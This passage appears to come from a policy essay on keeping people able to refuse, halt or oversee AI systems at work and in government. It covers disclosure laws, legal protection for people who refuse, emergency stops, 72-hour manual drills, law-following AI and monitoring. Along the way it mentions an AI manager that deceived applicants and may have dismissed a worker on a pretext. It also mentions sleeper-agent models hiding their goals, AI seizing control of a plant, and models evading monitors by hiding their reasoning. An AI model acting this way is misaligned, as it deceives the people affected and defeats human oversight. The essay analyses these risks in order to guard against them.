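These descriptions are based on Khan's survey of August 2026. The California bill on employment decisions is the most relevant to the dismissal at Andon Market. Such a rule would have required the people who reviewed Luna's recommendation to look into the employee's record themselves. Their investigation might also expose an AI that was using lateness as a pretext for removing someone who had refused an order.

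Some bills are weak enough to be counterproductive. Khan describes versions in which any human review, for example of a healthcare document, exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI, so even a hurried glance would remove that safeguard. An earlier version of SB 1011 also banned performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting the AI's recommendations. That ban would have made the right to override more useful, because an engineer with a quota of approvals may not feel free to override the AI.

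Employers may suspect that these bills are really meant to protect jobs. Sometimes they are, and Crootof and colleagues point out that people often present this aim as a concern about errors. Protecting jobs is a legitimate goal, but a doctor who keeps a veto for that reason could harm patients by overruling the machine when it is right. Legislators who admit they want to preserve jobs can at least compare the benefit with the loss of accuracy.

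### Telling people that an AI is in charge

Some applicants and suppliers would refuse to deal with an AI if they knew it was one. Two rules in the AI Act should help them find out. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Makers of systems that deal directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The second rule has little effect when an AI places an order with another company's software, because no person reads the notice.

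Disclosure mainly helps people notice that they are dealing with an AI. It may not change their behaviour much, since only some of the obedience experiments found that participants obeyed a machine less readily than a person. The notice will also become less informative as AI buyers become common. If nine in ten of the distributor's customers use AI agents, she has little reason to be suspicious of one that does. She would learn more from a notice that named the person who authorised the purchase, explained what it was for and gave a phone number she could check independently.

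Disclosure mostly burdens honest businesses. Luna hid from applicants that it was an AI because it expected to lose good ones, and a business that always disclosed its AI manager might lose some too. A dishonest business can lie, so somebody has to check what businesses disclose. A marketplace such as RentAHuman could itself label the listings that come through programmatic channels, instead of relying on what posters write.

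Telling workers about an AI manager also gives them little influence over what it does. In a presentation on algorithmic management, Karolinska Institutet (2026), the Swedish medical university, advises that co-determination is more effective than transparency alone. In co-determination, employees and unions negotiate over whether and how an employer uses such software. The university also recommends assessing risks before, during and after the software is introduced, and trying it on a small scale first. This advice is about healthy working conditions, but a small trial could also reveal that an AI is splitting jobs so that nobody can see what the work is for.

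### Protecting people who refuse

Legal protection makes people more likely to act on a suspicion. Existing rights to refuse mostly cover danger to the worker, so a new law could extend them to AI orders that workers reasonably believe would seriously harm others. It could also let workers delay carrying out an order until they have spoken to a human manager.

A liability law meant to keep workers' judgement independent of AI systems should protect reasonable decisions to override a recommendation at least as well as reasonable decisions to accept one. Khan mentions a California bill, AB 2575, that would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. This is fair to a nurse who had no real say, and it responds to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest worker takes the blame for a system's failure. But if the law protects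 a nurse who follows a bad recommendation and leaves her liable for wrongly overriding a good one, she has a reason to follow every recommendation.

Soldiers and intelligence staff need someone to report their suspicions to, since they can rarely discuss them openly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests reforming whistleblower rules so that people in national security can talk to Congress. A soldier who isn't sure whether an order is lawful could then report it without having to decide alone whether to disobey. The government would object that more people would handle its secrets, so the rules would need to specify which members or committees may hear them.

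Refusing is also easier for people who can afford to lose their jobs. Martin Linder argues in *Ett nödstopp för AI skulle stärka svenska modellen*, an October 2026 column in Arbetsvärlden, that Swedish workers have accepted new technology partly because they could rely on unemployment insurance. He says a private-sector office worker on the median wage now receives less than half of their former pay from the 201st day without work. Linder is writing about people whose jobs AI changes or removes, but the same drop in income would frighten someone considering whether to refuse an order.

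The main objection to stronger protection is that people can abuse it. A fitter might invent a safety concern to win a pay dispute, or refuse a legitimate order because he dislikes his manager. Requiring a reasonable belief in serious harm excludes some of these cases, and a quick decision by an outsider limits the damage from the rest. The employer can also still give the work to someone else.

### A power to halt the AI

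In his column, Linder also proposes an emergency stop for AI. He presents it as a way to strengthen the Swedish model, in which unions and employers settle many workplace questions by agreement.

Such a stop could copy the Swedish safety representative's power to halt dangerous work. At the plant, the representative could suspend the AI's authority to issue work orders and buy materials, while people and the ordinary control system kept the reactor safe. The employer couldn't get around the stop by finding another fitter, and would have to persuade an inspector before restoring that authority.

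This would help with three of the four conditions if the representative could also see the AI's orders together and had legal protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a harmful plan, a 60 per cent chance of judging it harmful and a 75 per cent chance of acting, and that nobody can bypass her. She would stop 36 per cent of harmful plans (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75), three times as many as the worker in the original model.

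Swedish employers seem to take the existing power seriously, since they have asked the work environment authority to lift representatives' stops more than 1,000 times over a period of years, according to Aktuellt i Politiken's *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp*. But those stops were for dangers such as violence or bad air, which an inspector can assess on a visit. Few inspectors could tell within a day whether an AI's purchasing plan was dangerous. The authority would need specialists, or the stop would last much longer and cost much more. Simon Vinge, of the union Akademikerförbundet SSR, suggests in *Lita inte på Anthropics prospekt* that unions should have "AI police", because an AI company's promises cannot replace union and democratic power.

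Representatives may also struggle to tell when to use the power. *AI kommer i små steg* (Feldbaum, 2026) reports that AI has come to 83 per cent of the workplaces where the white-collar union Unionen has a club, but only 16 per cent have negotiated over it. Part of the problem, as the title suggests, is that AI arrives in small steps, and it is hard to know which of them to negotiate about. A representative might accept a scheduling tool in March and an update in June, then find in September that the tool is assigning all the work.

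She could also halt a harmless system to save her colleagues' jobs or to put pressure on the employer. The authority's review limits how long she can keep the system halted, and a union could remove a representative who did this repeatedly. But some mistaken stops are unavoidable, and their cost depends heavily on whether the plant can run without its AI.

### Running without AI for 72 hours

The plant could find this out by switching the AI off for 72 hours and having its staff run the site. Such a drill makes people more willing to act, because an operator who has run the reactor by hand will be less afraid to press the stop button. It also helps them notice problems, since they have to know what normal temperatures and flows look like without a summary from the AI.

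People who mostly supervise automation can lose the ability to do the work themselves, a problem engineers call skill fade. The Boeing 737 Max shows the value of testing people instead of assuming they will cope. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after failures in an automated flight-control system. Crootof and colleagues report that in later simulator tests, pilots used the wrong procedures for emergencies involving that system. Boeing had not required simulator training for the system, but now does.

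Chemical plants are at an earlier stage. In a 35-day field test in Japan, Yokogawa and JSR let an AI control part of a chemical plant, with separate safety systems ready to shut it down. Automatic shutdown can make a reactor safe within seconds, but it doesn't show that the staff could restart the reactor and run it for three days.

In a useful drill, the plant would decide beforehand who may switch the AI off and which events should prompt them to, such as corrupted sensor data or a conflict between the AI's advice and what an operator can see. Managers would time how long the staff took to bring the reactor under stable manual control, with a target of perhaps 30 minutes. Afterwards, the AI would only give advice until someone had compared its recommendations with what the operators did.

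A drill in which staff run a plant without the AI may reduce production only modestly. If the AI raises output by 10 per cent and the staff can match the old rate without it, a three-day drill loses about a quarter of a day's production. If they can run the plant at only half its current speed, the drill loses a day and a half of production, but that result would be a good reason to train them. A hospital would have to be more careful, since a badly planned drill could hurt patients, and might start with a simulation or a single ward.

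Drills can also become a formality. A manager might schedule one for a quiet week, bring in retired operators and report a success. An inspector could prevent this by choosing the date and insisting on normal staffing. Even a properly run drill covers only a short outage, but a 72-hour drill would last longer than the 48 hours the inspector in the earlier example needed to arrive.

### AI systems that refuse

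If AI systems replace people who could have refused orders, developers could build those systems to refuse too. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and decline to help with coups, and that systems doing AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties into later models. Governments could write these rules into their contracts and laws. The broader proposal, called law-following AI, is that developers train government systems to obey the law rather than just their instructions. It is meant to restore the third condition, acting, in jobs that people no longer do.

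Advocates still have to settle which laws an AI should follow, how it should decide whether an action would probably break one, and where the requirement should apply. An AI that treated every minor rule as absolute might refuse to drive an ambulance through a red light. So Forethought also considers a narrower rule against helping to undermine the constitutional order, though it accepts that this would be hard to assess. Soldiers face the same difficulty when lawyers confidently defend an unlawful order in a memo.

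There is limited evidence that this would work. In the dishonesty experiments, models usually cheated when asked, though an explicit ban reduced the cheating. This suggests that rules can change a model's behaviour, but they have to be kept where a dishonest boss can't delete them. Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make the systems break their rules before a government relies on those systems.

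A model that refuses too readily is dangerous too. If it mistakes a lawful order to defend a city for an unlawful attack, every unit that runs on it may stop at once. Forethought also concedes that strict rules could slow a democracy's adoption of AI while its rivals move ahead, and prefers safeguards that don't make the systems much less capable.

A leader planning a coup could try to remove the rules first. Forethought admits this, but argues that some safeguards, such as oversight by a legislature, are outside any one person's control. In the United States, it notes, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time, while a statute would be harder to remove.

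### When every copy gives the same answer

Replacing many people with copies of one model also removes much of the benefit of having many people. In the earlier example, a coup needed ten human commanders who each refused with probability 0.3, and it went ahead about 3 per cent of the time. Suppose ten copies of one model replace them, and the model refuses 90 per cent of unlawful orders. Identical copies that receive the same order will tend to give the same answer, so in the worst case the coup goes ahead 10 per cent of the time. That is more than three times as often as with the human commanders, even though each copy is three times as likely to refuse.

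Forethought recommends buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Whether this helps depends on how many of the systems a plotter needs. Suppose three developers supply the army, and each one's model independently refuses 90 per cent of unlawful orders. A coup that needs all three models would go ahead 0.1 per cent of the time, but a coup that needs only one of them would go ahead about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if there were a single supplier. So the army should also follow Forethought's recommendation that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

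The three models may not fail independently either. Their developers train them on much of the same text, and a false report of a rebellion could deceive all three.

The US military already buys from several companies. According to Fudan University, the Department of War cleared eight firms in May 2026 to supply AI for its classified networks, saying it wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock". Having eight suppliers protects the military if one fails, but it also makes each one easier to replace. If one company's model refuses an order, officials can turn to another company's, much as China's leaders found other officers when General Xu refused.

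An AI's own refusal is least useful when the AI is the source of the trouble. It works best when the owner has harmful aims, because a worker can't expose the owner by phoning the head office. An AI that has mistaken a dangerous plan for a safe one won't refuse to carry it out. An AI with goals of its own has no reason to refuse its own plan, and may behave lawfully in every test until it has a chance to act. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals in this way. If one of them helped to train its successors, it could pass the hidden goal on to a whole workforce.

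A separate system could watch for this. Forethought proposes logging how governments use AI and automatically flagging suspicious behaviour to an oversight body. It argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they "think out loud". That advantage would shrink if models could plan harmful actions without writing down their reasoning. The monitoring system should come from a different developer, since a copy of the suspect model might share its goals.

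Developers also have to decide what an AI may do besides refuse an order. If the system at the paint-ingredient plant locks the owner out of the controls, it has taken over the plant. If it only leaves a valve shut and tells the engineer why, people can still open the valve by hand when the system is wrong. A hostile owner could have the valve opened too, but he would have to find an operator willing to do it.
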